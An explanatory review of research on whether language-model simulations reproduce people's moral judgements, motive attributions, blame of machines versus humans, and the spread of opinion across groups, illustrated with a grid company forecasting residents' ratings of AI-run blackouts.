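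The new cases were both unfamiliar and unlabelled, so the experiment cannot show which of these differences explains the fall. The comparison also put the models at a disadvantage, because Kilov and colleagues selected the best human answer to each case but used each model's first answer. GPT-4o had edited the new stories, which might have helped it. People judged the quality of moral reasoning, which does not test whether a model can predict what people will say.

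If the company gives simulated residents a summary of each blackout, their ratings will depend partly on what whoever wrote it thought worth mentioning. Real residents don't depend on a summary, because they lived through the blackout. The company could show some of them the fuller record, or ask what they remember, before it decides what the summary should contain.

### The same verdict with kinder motives

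A simulation that notices the right facts and reaches people's verdict may still interpret the behaviour differently. In the story of the physician who learns of fraudulent billing, Wu and Dreher asked about four possible motives as well as moral character. This table gives the change in each rating, on a six-point scale, when the physician reported the fraud instead of staying silent:

| | People | Five models |
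|---|---|---|
| Moral character | +1.23 | +0.62 to +2.61 |
| Sense of duty | +2.55 | +0.62 to +4.95 |
| Wish to help others | −0.01 | +0.65 to +3.52 |
| Self-interest | −0.80 | −3.07 to −0.31 |
| Wish to harm or humiliate | +0.66 | −0.38 to +0.49 |

Besides adding a wish to help that people did not see, the models mostly left out the hostility towards the colleague that people suspected.

Perceived hostility was also more weakly related to the models' verdicts than to people's. Among people, each extra point of perceived hostility was associated with a character rating about 0.14 points lower, with the other motives held constant. In most of the models the drop was less than half as large, and four of the five differed from people by a statistically significant amount. This evidence is weaker because the models' ratings bunched near the top of the scale, which can distort such relationships.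 The motive and character ratings also came in a single response, so they cannot show that a perceived motive caused the verdict, in people or in models.

A model might give low ratings for malice because it has learned that accusing a whistleblower is an undesirable thing to write, even though something inside it registers the possibility. Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, looked for such a gap in Google's Gemma 4 12B, whose internal numbers are open to inspection. They used linear probes, which are weighted sums of those numbers that researchers fit to detect one property. To fit the probes, they wrote 70 everyday events in four versions each, one for each motive. They then put the probe's reading and the model's own rating on a common scale, where 1 is the level for texts that state the motive outright and 0 is the level for texts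 that state an opposite motive. For a physician who reported the fraud within the clinic, the results were:

| Motive | Internal reading | Model's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | 0.69 | 1.18 |
| Wish to help others | 0.05 | 0.79 |
| Self-interest | −0.11 | −0.15 |
| Wish to harm | 0.10 | −0.02 |

For self-interest and malice, the model's ratings and the internal readings were not statistically distinguishable, so the probes found no sign of suspicion inside the model that was absent from its answers. For duty and helpfulness, the ratings were well above the internal readings. Wu and Shi conclude that the malice missing from the answers is also missing inside the model, while the extra virtue is added when the model answers. A probe of this kind can miss information that the model stores in a more complicated form, and the result comes from one fairly small model.

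The tendency to judge the physician more kindly than people do is more widespread. In October 2026, Wu and Shi put the same questions to four Claude models, including Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1. All four rated the physician who reported as more eager to help, less self-interested and less hostile than people did, so this difference persists in recent models.

An experiment with free-text answers suggests that the difference would matter when a case leaves a person's motive unstated. In an earlier study, 201 people read about an insurance employee who learned that colleagues had given customers misleading advice, and explained in their own words why the employee kept quiet or reported it. Between 8.5 and 16.3 per cent of their answers, depending on what the employee did, mentioned a wish to harm, embarrass or get back at the colleagues. At most 1 per cent of Gemma's answers did. When Wu and Shi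 added a sentence that gave the employee a grudge, Gemma's figure rose to between 55 and 93 per cent. When they instead added a sentence of similar length about moving an armchair, it was 7 per cent or less.

Gemma can therefore attribute malice when the text supplies a reason, but some people suspect it without one. Residents whose bills have just risen sharply may assume that the grid company protects the hospital's district for publicity. A persona prompt with a resident's age, income and address would not include that suspicion, and the company could add it only if it already knew that residents felt that way.

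Correcting the model's ratings of each motive separately would also be hard. Wu and Shi shifted Gemma's internal numbers in the direction of malice until its average rating for malice matched people's. This also nearly corrected its ratings of self-interest, but it increased the model's overestimate of the wish to help from 0.53 to 0.78 points.

### The same verdict on different grounds

Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, compared stated reasons across a much wider range of cases. They chose 500 items from ETHICS, a public collection of short moral scenarios, and had three people judge each. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the majority verdict on 88 to 89 per cent of the items. For three of the five kinds of case, people and models also chose their reasons from a fixed list.

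In one item, someone asks whether you are supposed to pay with cash at the toll booth, and the reply is no, because the car is stolen. Everyone rejected the excuse, but two of the three people marked it as irrelevant to the duty to pay, while every model marked it as morally wrong. Across the items about duties and excuses, people's most common reason was that the excuse was irrelevant (37.9 per cent of their choices), while the three leading models' most common reason was that it was morally wrong (57 per cent).

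When people did give a moral principle for these cases, they chose promise-keeping most often, at 26.9 per cent. The models chose it much less often and put more weight on harm, respect and justice. If the grid company broke a promise to give a day's warning, simulated residents might object as strongly as real ones but complain mainly about the hardship.

The gap looks smaller after accounting for human disagreement. Machidon and colleagues measured the overlap between two judges' lists of principles by dividing the number both chose by the number either chose. If one judge picks harm and trust and another picks harm and respect, the overlap is one third. In the cases about duties, the average overlap was 0.235 between a person and a model, but only 0.265 between two people. In everyday cases the figures were 0.350 and 0.420. No simulation could be expected to agree with individual people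 about principles much more than they agree with one another. The stronger evidence of a difference is that the models as a group favoured different reasons from the people as a group.

There were only five human annotators, with a broadly Central European background, and another five might have favoured different principles. A model's stated reason also may not be what produced its verdict, so these results show only that models describe the cases differently from people. To find out whether a model will respond differently, the company has to change the case.

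### When different reasons change the forecast

Suppose a fair blackout starts with a rating of 7. Residents take off 2 points if the company breaks its promise to warn them and 1 point if the outage is long. The simulation takes off 1 point for the broken promise and 2 for the long outage.

| Case | Residents | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Warning given, short outage | 7 | 7 |
| Promise broken, long outage | 4 | 4 |
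| Promise broken, short outage | 5 | 6 |
| Warning given, long outage | 6 | 5 |

If past blackouts were all of the first two kinds, the simulation would match residents perfectly, with a correlation of 1 and no error. Testing another thousand such cases would not reveal the difference between the simulation and the residents, but that difference also wouldn't matter for forecasting one more blackout of the same kind.

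Suppose the company plans to give reliable warnings but make the outages longer, and will go ahead only if the average rating is at least 5.5. Residents would rate this plan 6, but the simulation would rate it 5, so a company relying on the simulation would drop a plan that residents accept. It would make the opposite mistake with a plan for short outages and no warning, which residents would reject. The reasons behind the ratings matter here because short outages and reliable warnings no longer occur together. A new AI system can easily cause this, since it may combine features in ways that human operators never did.

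The company can look for such differences by changing one feature at a time and comparing how far people's and the model's judgements move. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, did this with 22 models, without any trick wording. They started from 302 ambiguous dilemmas in which someone could break a moral rule for a good reason, such as killing a gang leader to save hostages. They spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule, described the victims' suffering vividly, or replaced strangers with people close to the decision-maker, such as family. Nearly all the models became more willing to break the rule, typically by 5 to 15 percentage points.

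A survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas found that their judgements shifted by about as much as the models' did. People shifted most when the victims were close to them (12.2 points) and least when the benefits were spelled out (8.3 points), whereas spelling out the benefits had the largest effect on most of the models.

Agreement on the original dilemmas was also a poor guide to whether a model would respond to changes in them as people did. Sauter and Schirmer sorted verdicts into breaking the rule, keeping it or undecided. Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched people on half of the original dilemmas, but when family replaced strangers, the rank correlation between the shifts in its judgements and in people's was only 0.09. OpenHermes, a much smaller model, matched people on 35 per cent of the originals, but its shifts correlated with people's at 0.52 for the benefits and 0.61 for the suffering.

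These correlations are probably too low, because the human survey was small. If the 132 people were spread evenly over four versions of each dilemma, about 33 answered each one. Chance alone would then typically move the measured human shift for a single dilemma by up to 12 points, about as much as the real shifts. Even a perfect simulation would correlate only modestly with such noisy figures. The survey is better evidence of the average shifts, where much of the noise cancels out, than of which model follows people most closely from one dilemma to the next.

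## Do models judge an AI's decisions as people judge them?

In the comparisons so far, nearly everyone whose conduct people and models have rated is human, including the physician in Wu and Dreher's story. The grid company wants to forecast ratings of a machine, and people often judge the same act differently depending on who or what did it. A simulation could therefore match people's judgements of every human wrongdoer and still be wrong about how residents would judge the grid system.

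### Harm, intention and blame

In *How Humans Judge Machines*, Hidalgo and colleagues (2021) gave 5,904 people in the United States short scenarios, randomly assigning each person to a version with either a human or a machine. People tended to judge the machine more harshly when the scenario involved physical harm, and the human more harshly when it involved unfairness. By that pattern, residents would judge the AI system more harshly than a human dispatcher if a power cut stopped someone's ventilator, but would judge the dispatcher more harshly if the same poor district lost power in every shortage.

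Part of the explanation is that people judge machines mainly by the harm they do, and humans by harm and intention together. Scientific American's *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines* describes the human side as a multiplication. An invented, much simplified version shows what follows. Let harm and perceived intention run from 0 to 1, and suppose

blame for a human = harm × intention

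blame for a machine = 0.5 × harm.

For an accident with a harm of 0.8 and an intention of 0.1, the human scores 0.08 and the machine 0.40. If the same harm looks deliberate, with an intention of 0.9, the human's score rises to 0.72 and the machine's stays at 0.40. According to Hidalgo and colleagues, intention explains most of the harshness towards unfair humans, but not why machines that cause physical harm get worse ratings.

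Liu and Du (2022) studied crashes in semi-automated cars, where a driver and an automated system share control. Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Road Rage Against the Machine*, reanalysed one of their experiments, in which 325 Chinese adults read a news report of a fatal crash caused by either the driver or the automated system. On a scale from 1 to 10, blame averaged 7.42 for the driver and 7.92 for the system and its manufacturer. The Society for Risk Analysis' *People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver* reports that participants also wanted more compensation for victims when the system caused the crash. Liu and Du suspect that these crashes arouse stronger negative feelings.

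The comparison is slightly unfair because only one side includes a company, and people might blame a car maker more than a driver for reasons unrelated to automation. That probably isn't the whole explanation, since *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* reports a similar result from 198 people who rated only the driver, human or machine, for the same mistakes.

### Dilemmas

A system that shares out scarce electricity has to choose the harm, whereas nobody chooses it in a crash. *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?* (Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, 2015) reports two experiments with 316 people on whether to sacrifice one person to save several. People expected a robot to make the sacrifice more than they expected a human to, and they blamed the robot more than the human for failing to make it. They blamed a human more for making the sacrifice than for doing nothing.

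A military version produced a different pattern. Participants read about a drone strike that would stop a terrorist attack but endanger a child. According to the summary in *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming*, people held a human pilot far more responsible for cancelling the strike than for launching it, but blamed artificial agents about equally for either. Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz (2017), in *AI in the Sky*, think this is because people less readily see a machine as part of a social structure, such as an army, that can justify its members' actions. People might therefore blame a human dispatcher less than an AI system for following the same official priority list.

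### When the difference shrinks or reverses

Chen and Xie (2026), in *The Alignment Target Problem*, returned to a scenario that Malle's group had used, in which a runaway mine train will kill four miners unless someone diverts it towards one. They divided 1,002 American adults among four versions:

| Whom the question was about | Permissible to divert (%) | Should divert (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A repairman | 71.1 | 73.1 |
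| A repair robot | 71.1 | 78.7 |
| A repair robot, with a mention that company engineers had programmed it | 61.8 | 68.3 |
| The engineers, on how to program the robot | 62.9 | 65.3 |

Ratings of the repairman and the robot did not differ significantly on either question. But mentioning the engineers lowered approval of the robot's act by about ten points, though the act was the same. Chen and Xie suggest that people apply stricter moral rules once they see human design behind a machine, and that they may expect more of programmers, who have time to think, than of someone at the scene. The evidence is stronger for "should" than for "permissible". On "permissible", chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between the two robot versions about 3 per cent of the time. The grid company might likewise get different ratings for the same blackout if it wrote "the AI cut off the district"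 or "the AI, which our engineers programmed, cut off the district".

The difference also depends on what the machine is like. In *Humans, machines, and double standards?*, people rated human drivers' actions as morally better than those of autonomous vehicles, but the gap narrowed when the vehicle was more humanlike. *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) reports that the more agency people think a machine has (roughly, the capacity to plan and act), the more they judge it as they would a human. Thinking that the machine can feel does not have this effect.

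When a human and a machine share control and both fail, people can shift the blame to the human. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* found that people mainly blamed the driver, even though they acknowledged that the driver had become less able to step in. People could blame the company's human operator, who is supposed to catch the system's mistakes, in the same way.

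Other results contradict a general bias towards judging machines more harshly. After an immoral act, participants in *The AI Double Standard* (2024) attributed more negative moral agency (roughly, a capacity to do wrong) to a human assistant than to an AI one. People also don't always want robots to save the greater number. In *Innocence over utilitarianism*, which covers eight experiments with 3,752 people, they preferred a robot that rescued one innocent accident victim to one that rescued the two people who had caused the accident. The company therefore can't correct a simulation by making every rating of the AI system harsher by the same amount.

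### GPT-4 on human and machine drivers

Chu and colleagues, including Liu, tested whether OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 show the same difference as people. For their first study, in 2023, they presented the semi-automated crash scenario to both models in Chinese. They treated each new chat as a separate participant and aimed for 90 chats per version.

GPT-4 gave the human driver an average of 8.30 for blame and the automated system and its maker 9.01. GPT-3.5 showed no significant difference. As a standardised effect, d, GPT-4's gap was 0.99, compared with 0.27 for people, so GPT-4 appears almost four times as biased against the machine. Most of that comes from the small spread of GPT-4's answers, as in the example of the day's warning:

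people: 0.50 / 1.85 = 0.27

GPT-4: 0.71 / 0.72 = 0.99.

If GPT-4's answers had varied as much as people's, its d would have been about 0.38 (0.71 / 1.85). Its gap in points was also about two fifths larger than people's, and its ratings of both drivers were about a point higher.

The second study used four of Hidalgo and colleagues' scenarios, in English. In two of them someone runs in front of the car, and in the other two a tree falls, so the driver has bad luck rather than making a mistake. The models rated the act and the driver on scales from 0 to 1, with 132 chats for each driver in each scenario. The table gives the driverless car's rating relative to the human driver's:

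| | People | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness of the act | Higher | Higher (+0.08) | Higher (+0.07) |
| Moral rightness | Lower | Lower (−0.08) | No clear difference |
| Intention | Higher | Lower (−0.08) | No clear difference |
| Responsibility | Higher | Lower in the two falling-tree cases | Lower (−0.07) |

Chu and colleagues did not have the original human data, so they could compare the direction of effects but not their size. GPT-4's judgements matched people's on harm and rightness but differed on intention and responsibility. Both models' explanations were typically that a driverless car runs on algorithms and has no intentions, and that its developers and operators share the responsibility.

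That second explanation may account for the apparent conflict with the first study, where the question treated the system and its manufacturer as one party, so the model could not divide the blame between them. People held the machine more responsible under either wording. A company that asked simulated residents about "the AI system" could therefore get a more lenient answer than one that asked about "the AI system and the company that made it", and might mistake that leniency for public opinion.

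### A crash the models had not seen

For the third study, Chu and colleagues wrote a new scenario, to rule out memorised answers. On a cold and windy day, a supermarket's vehicle swerves to avoid another that suddenly changes lane, goes out of control and kills a pedestrian on the pavement. Either a human driver or a fully automated system is in control. They collected answers from 259 Chinese adults and from 234 chats with each model in November 2023. These are the ratings for blame:

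| | Human driver | Machine and its maker | Gap | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5.24 | 6.73 | 1.49 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4 | 3.80 | 6.72 | 2.92 | 3.05 |
| GPT-3.5 | 5.35 | 6.38 | 1.03 | 1.31 |

Both models blamed the machine more, as people did, but they could have learned a general attitude to driverless cars from their training data. GPT-4's gap was about twice as large as people's even when measured in points, so its exaggeration here is not just an effect of uniform answers. The participants were Chinese and the prompts were in English, which might explain some of the mismatch.

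GPT-4's blame rating for the machine is almost exactly right, but its rating for the human driver is 1.44 points too low. Suppose a company had checked GPT-4 only on the human driver, just as most validation studies cover only human decisions, and had added 1.44 points to every rating to correct the error. Its forecast for the machine would have risen from 6.72 to 8.16, which is 1.43 points too high. In the first study, the same correction would have left an error of only about 0.2 points, because GPT-4's errors for the two drivers were similar. A company with data only on human decisions could not tell whether the correction would work for the machine.

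GPT-4's ratings of negative feeling were also higher for the machine's crash (8.50 against 8.11), while people's ratings were almost the same for both crashes. The emotion that Liu and Du had proposed therefore probably doesn't explain why people blamed the machine more in this case. GPT-4 reproduced the extra blame, but with a difference in feeling that people did not report.

### Do newer models differ?

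GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are several generations old, and no one seems to have published a repeat of these three studies with current models. The closest substitute concerns trust rather than blame. In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026) asked eight models in mid-2024 to rate their trust in a human expert and in an algorithm, from 1 to 100, for 27 tasks such as recommending music and flying a plane. All eight rated the human higher on average, by 5 to 31 points. People in an earlier study also favoured the human, in 77 per cent of tasks.

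Asking the models in a different way produced the opposite bias. Bo and colleagues showed them ten past predictions by a human and ten by an algorithm, along with the actual outcomes, and told them to bet on one or the other. Most of the models favoured the algorithm, often when its record was worse, whereas people tend to avoid an algorithm once they have seen it make mistakes. Compared with a plain "algorithm", the models trusted an "expert algorithm" more and an "LLM agent" less.

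When Bo and colleagues repeated the work in January 2026 with GPT-5, Llama 4 and Claude 4.5 models, the average gap in stated trust had almost disappeared, and the models rated the algorithm above the human more often than before. The researchers warn that newer models may be less suitable for simulating people, who have such biases. But the human ratings date from 2019, and public attitudes to algorithms have been changing, so the new models may be closer to people's current attitudes than this comparison suggests. Trust is also an imperfect guide to blame. Residents who trust the grid system more than a dispatcher might blame it more when it fails, because they expected better.

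### Who people think made the judgement

People's agreement with a moral judgement also varies with who they think made it. This would matter if the company published the system's reasons for each power cut.

Moral Turing tests, which ask people to tell a machine's moral judgements from a human's, give some evidence. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, showed 286 American adults ten pairs of short passages on why an act was or wasn't wrong. GPT-4 had written one passage in each pair and a university student the other. The researchers had picked the best student answers from a class of 68. Participants, who did not yet know that a machine was involved, agreed more with GPT-4's passages and rated their author as more virtuous, fair and trustworthy. Once told, 80 per cent of them identified the machine's passage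 in more than half the pairs. They did not rate the passages again, so the experiment can't show whether knowing about the machine changed their agreement.

In *A moral Turing test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) had 230 people read answers to moral and non-moral scenarios, some written by humans and some by two models of the GPT-3.5 family. Participants guessed who wrote each answer and said whether they agreed with it. For the most personal dilemmas, such as whether to push someone off a footbridge, they agreed more with the models' answers than with the human ones. However, they agreed less with answers they believed a machine had written than with those they believed a human had written. For these personal dilemmas, the effect of belief was clear with the older model but not with the newer one.

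The participants formed these beliefs themselves, so the disagreement may have come first. Someone who dislikes an answer that counts lives saved may conclude that only a machine would write it. Garcia and colleagues found that words such as "lives" and "save" predicted disagreement, and they suggest that people may expect AI to reason this way. An experiment that randomly labelled the same text "human" or "AI" would separate the two explanations.

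### What a simulation would have to reproduce

To capture all this, a simulation would need to match people's rating of the machine and also the gap,

gap for a case = average rating of the machine − average rating of the human,

for each kind of case. The gap can change sign between an accident and an unfair rota, and it can change when a question mentions the engineers. A model that is always a little harsher on machines would reproduce the average gap and get many individual cases wrong.

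It would also need to reflect what residents believe about who made the decision. If a share p of readers think an AI wrote the company's explanation, then

agreement = p × agreement if AI + (1 − p) × agreement if human.

Suppose 80 per cent of residents would accept the explanation from a human planner and 65 per cent would accept it from an AI. If 40 per cent of residents suspect that an AI wrote it, 74 per cent overall would accept it. If a new rule forces the company to label the text as AI-written, acceptance falls to 65 per cent. A simulation whose prompt doesn't say who wrote the explanation gives a single figure, and the company would not know which of these situations that figure describes.

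### Which kinds of AI decision have a direct comparison?

The best evidence is on driving, because Chu and colleagues compared people's and models' judgements of the same machine's conduct. This evidence covers only crashes and two old models. The Moral Machine comparisons also involve self-driving cars, but they are about what the car should do rather than how people judge it afterwards.

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) compares models with people on which of two patients should receive a transplant, based on details such as their ages and drinking habits. This tests whether a model would choose as people would, not whether people would accept the choice from an AI. *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* describes research in which people accepted a decision to medicate a patient by force when a human made it but not when a machine did. Bigman and Gray found a broader reluctance to let machines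 make moral decisions at all, including medical, legal and military ones, in the nine studies of *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*. A simulation that always picked the patient people would pick could miss both reactions.

No well-known study directly compares models' and people's judgements of AI decisions in welfare, policing or content moderation, although some may exist. Bo and colleagues' experiment included the task of predicting whether an offender will commit another crime, but it measured trust in the predictor rather than judgements of a decision about the offender.

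There also seems to be no direct comparison for power cuts. The closest work is on dividing scarce resources in general. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025) had models act as planners and found that they tended to put efficiency ahead of fairness and to tolerate large inequalities, whereas people care a good deal about equal outcomes. GPT-4o came closer to people's preferences when it chose from a list of options. Chen and Xie cite a 2025 study by Kneer and Viehoff in which people wanted an AI to choose fairness over the greatest total benefit more often than they wanted a human to. If both findings carry over to electricity, simulated residents would be too ready to approve an efficient but unequal allocation, and the error would be larger for the AI system than for a human dispatcher. The models in the first study made allocations rather than judging someone else's,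 so the company would still have to test this with its own residents.

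## Do simulated groups disagree as real people and populations do?

Most of the evidence so far concerns average ratings, and a plan can have a tolerable average while a few people bear nearly all of the harm. Suppose a tenth of the city's residents live in two outlying districts, and everyone rates two plans on the 1-to-7 fairness scale:

| | Rate it 1 | Rate it 3 | Rate it 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
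| Rotate the cuts among all districts | 0% | 100% | 0% | 3.0 |
| Always cut the two outlying districts | 10% | 70% | 20% | 3.0 |

Everyone mildly dislikes the rotating cuts, but a tenth of residents find the fixed plan intolerable. A company that looked only at the averages would see no reason to prefer either plan.

To notice the problem, the company needs to know how much people differ between groups and within each group. Models often get both wrong, though the errors shrink when the prompt contains a lot of relevant information about each person.

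### Polls of simulated people

In September 2026 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, compared high-quality opinion polls with surveys of digital twins, which are simulated respondents built from profile information. The twins estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults (Smith, 2026, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*). They also exaggerated differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal (Smith, 2026, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, another chapter of the same report). Opinion polls are only indirect evidence about judgements of an AI's decisions. But if simulated residents were nearly unanimous about the fixed plan, the results would miss the tenth of residents who cannot accept it.

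*When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) compared three leading models with ten surveys from the United States and Canada. The models answered as groups defined by sex, age, education, race, income and employment. Using the survey's overall average for every group would have been more accurate than using the models' answers. The models were also less accurate for racial and ethnic minorities and for people with less education, low incomes or no work. On some questions, they erased differences in people's reported access to services.

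*Necessary for What?* (2026) found that models made groups look more alike than they are. The models kept differences in people's circumstances but reduced or reversed differences in their attitudes, especially for religion and ethnic origin.

Flattened differences seem to contradict the exaggerated ones that Pew found. Ratto, however, found both errors, depending on the topic, and a single mistake could produce both. Suppose half the city rents and half owns, and a model gives every persona the likeliest answer for its group:

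| | Renters who approve | Owners who approve | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First plan, residents | 40% | 60% | 20 points |
| First plan, simulation | 0% | 100% | 100 points |
| Second plan, residents | 60% | 80% | 20 points |
| Second plan, simulation | 100% | 100% | 0 points |

The simulation exaggerates the gap between the groups for the first plan and erases it for the second, and it makes each group look unanimous in both cases. Real models are less extreme, and this mistake would not explain why they sometimes reverse a difference between groups.

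For the first plan, the simulation also gets overall approval exactly right, at 50 per cent, because its errors for renters and owners cancel. Something similar happened in an earlier test by the polling firm Verasight, described in Morris and Leff's *Synthetic Sampling Report IV* (2026). Simulated answers to common political questions came within four percentage points of the real figures but contained many errors for subgroups. Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* reports that even the strongest simulation the firm could build reproduced overall partisan opinion only on a narrow set of prominent political questions. Verasight has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it sells surveys of real people, but Pew's and Ratto's results point to the same conclusion.

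*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports a more favourable result. Its simulation got the direction of group differences right 84.3 per cent of the time, on a measure where always predicting no difference would score 50 per cent. On questions held back from training, about 4.5 per cent of its simulated answers would have had to change to match the real distribution, compared with 5.6 per cent for the national figure. The simulation beat an overall average, which Ratto's models failed to do. Training probably helped, because the held-back questions came from the same families of surveys as the training questions. Getting the direction right is also a low standard for the grid company, since the simulation of the first plan above meets it even though its gap is five times too large.

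The company can't rely on people to catch these errors by checking whether the simulated residents seem realistic. In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026), participants sometimes accepted familiar stereotypes while questioning unfamiliar ones. In the paper's hypothetical example, a city's simulation shows conservative residents all preferring paper applications, which could lead planners to cut back their digital outreach. A planner who already believed this stereotype would find the simulation convincing.

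### Twins built from 500 answers

More information about each person might prevent these errors. Peng and colleagues tested this in 19 studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether someone would share a news article or apply for a job. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 answered new questions as each person's twin, first with the person's 500 or so earlier answers in the prompt and then with less information:

| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
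|---|---|---|
| None, with random answers | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| None, with the model's answers | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| About 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

The 500 answers hardly improved accuracy over the demographic facts, and chance could easily explain the difference. They improved the correlation more. Correlation can rise even when accuracy stays the same. Suppose one resident rates a plan 2 and another rates it 4. If both twins answer 3, each is a point off. If the twins answer 3 and 5, each is still a point off, but the company can tell which resident is more content.

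The twins' average answer typically differed from the human average by 0.35 standard deviations. Peng and colleagues calculate that asking ten people would give about the same error. A company that only wants an average and can reach ten residents would therefore gain little from twins like these. The twins were more useful for ranking people. An ordinary machine-learning model needed about 180 people's answers to the same question before it could rank the rest as well as the twins did.

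Peng and colleagues group the twins' errors into five distortions:

- **Too little individuality.** The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes.
- **Stereotyping.** A twin's answers were closer to those of a twin built from demographic facts alone than to the real person's.
- **Uneven accuracy.** Twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views.
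- **Ideological bias.** Twins trusted other people more than their human counterparts did, and were more favourable to technology.
- **Too much knowledge and rationality.** Twins tended to answer factual questions perfectly and to avoid common errors of reasoning.

The evidence for stereotyping is weaker than it looks. Passing moods and careless clicks affect people's answers in ways no simulation could match, so two simulations will tend to resemble each other more than either resembles a person, even without stereotyping.

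The bias towards technology matters most for AI moral decisions. The twins were more willing than people to accept hiring by algorithm, and they rated targeted online advertising as less intrusive. If the same bias extends to power grids, simulated residents will overstate how comfortable real residents would be with an AI system choosing which districts lose power. They may also take into account facts that some real residents will not know, such as that hospitals usually have their own generators.

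The small spread in the twins' answers is partly what good forecasting looks like. If forecasts have a correlation of r with people's answers, the forecasts with the smallest squared error satisfy

standard deviation of the forecasts = r × standard deviation of people's answers.

At a correlation of 0.20, the best forecasts vary only a fifth as much as people do, so their spread understates the spread of opinion. For example, if the company cannot tell which residents belong to the tenth who would rate the fixed plan 1, its best single forecast for every resident is 3, the average. If the model instead gives each resident a 10 per cent chance of answering 1, the results still include the objectors, even though nobody knows who they are.

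### Twins built from interviews

Park and colleagues report much better results for their interview-based twins. An earlier version of their study became known for a figure of 85 per cent. That was a normalised accuracy, as *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains:

normalised accuracy = twin's agreement with the person / person's agreement with their own answers two weeks later.

It doesn't mean that the twins gave the right answer 85 per cent of the time. The latest version uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. Dividing each accuracy by the participants' own consistency gives the last column:

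| Method | Correct answers | Normalised |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35.0% | 44% |
| The most common answer for everyone | 59.3% | 75% |
| Demographic persona | 60.4% | 76% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

A demographic persona had a normalised accuracy of 76 per cent, barely better than giving everyone the most common answer. The interviews and survey answers added 12 percentage points, a real gain in predicting individuals.

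A simulation can reach a normalised accuracy of 100 per cent without being perfect. Suppose a resident calls a plan fair on 80 per cent of days and unfair on the rest, depending on their mood. Their answers on two separate days will match 68 per cent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), but a twin that always answers "fair" will match them 80 per cent of the time. The twin's normalised accuracy would be 118 per cent (80 ÷ 68), even though it would never predict the resident's objections.

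The richer prompts also made the simulated population more varied. The spread of answers was 0.70 times as large as people's with demographic personas, and 0.87 times with interviews and surveys. The demographic personas' attitudes also matched their ideology much too closely. The average strength of the correlation between the two was 0.57, compared with 0.26 for people. Interviews and surveys reduced it only to 0.38, so residents who share a party may disagree about a blackout more often than even these twins do.

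Differences in accuracy between groups mostly narrowed too. The gap between the best- and worst-predicted ideological groups fell from 7.9 percentage points with demographic personas to 5.2 with interviews and surveys, and the gap between levels of education fell from 6.9 to 2.7. Race was a partial exception, because interviews without surveys widened a small gap between racial groups by 1.8 points.

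The interviews did not help predict how people share money. Participants played five games with real payments, including one in which they could give part of a sum to another person. On a scale from 0 to 1, the typical error was 0.27 with demographic personas and 0.29 with interviews and surveys. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, and people's own choices differed by 0.21 after two weeks. The twins also stayed too close to the choice that would earn the most money. Simulated residents could be similarly inaccurate for the grid company, because accepting a power cut to keep a hospital open also means giving something up for others. But residents give up nothing by rating a plan, so their ratings could be easier to predict than choices in the games.

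Three of the researchers co-founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of people, and a fourth owns shares in it. They collected the data before founding it but revised the study afterwards. They do not conclude that simulations should replace people.

### Why the two studies differ

Peng and colleagues point out that they calculated correlations across people, whereas the earlier version of Park and colleagues' study calculated them across questions. Suppose Ana rates three plans 6, 5 and 1, and Ben rates them 7, 3 and 3. A simulation that predicts 6, 4 and 2 for both has a correlation of 0.94 with Ana's ratings and 0.87 with Ben's, mainly because both like the first plan best. But because its predictions for Ana and Ben are identical, the company cannot use it to find out which of them objects more to a given plan.

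This accounts for only part of the disagreement. In the latest version of their paper, Park and colleagues also estimate how well the twins' answers track people's underlying attitudes on questions with ordered answers. The correlation is 0.64, compared with 0.76 for the same people's own answers two weeks later. Their method tends to give higher figures than an ordinary correlation, but probably not three times higher.

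A better explanation is that Park and colleagues' prompts contained more information relevant to the questions they asked. The survey answers covered attitudes close to the ones the twins had to predict, although the researchers removed the target questions. The interviews contained the answer to about one question in ten and provided some basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. Peng and colleagues' prompts were mostly personality, reasoning and economic tests, while their new questions ranged from luxury goods to misinformation.

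Both teams ran a check that supports this explanation. They trained conventional machine-learning models on people's answers to the target questions, to measure how well those answers could be predicted from the same kind of information the twins had. In Peng and colleagues' study, the model's correlation stayed below 0.29 even when it was trained on 650 people's answers. In Park and colleagues' study, a model that used demographics and survey answers reached 72.6 per cent accuracy, almost the same as the best twins. The twins in Peng and colleagues' study therefore did poorly partly because the 500 answers contained little information about the new questions.

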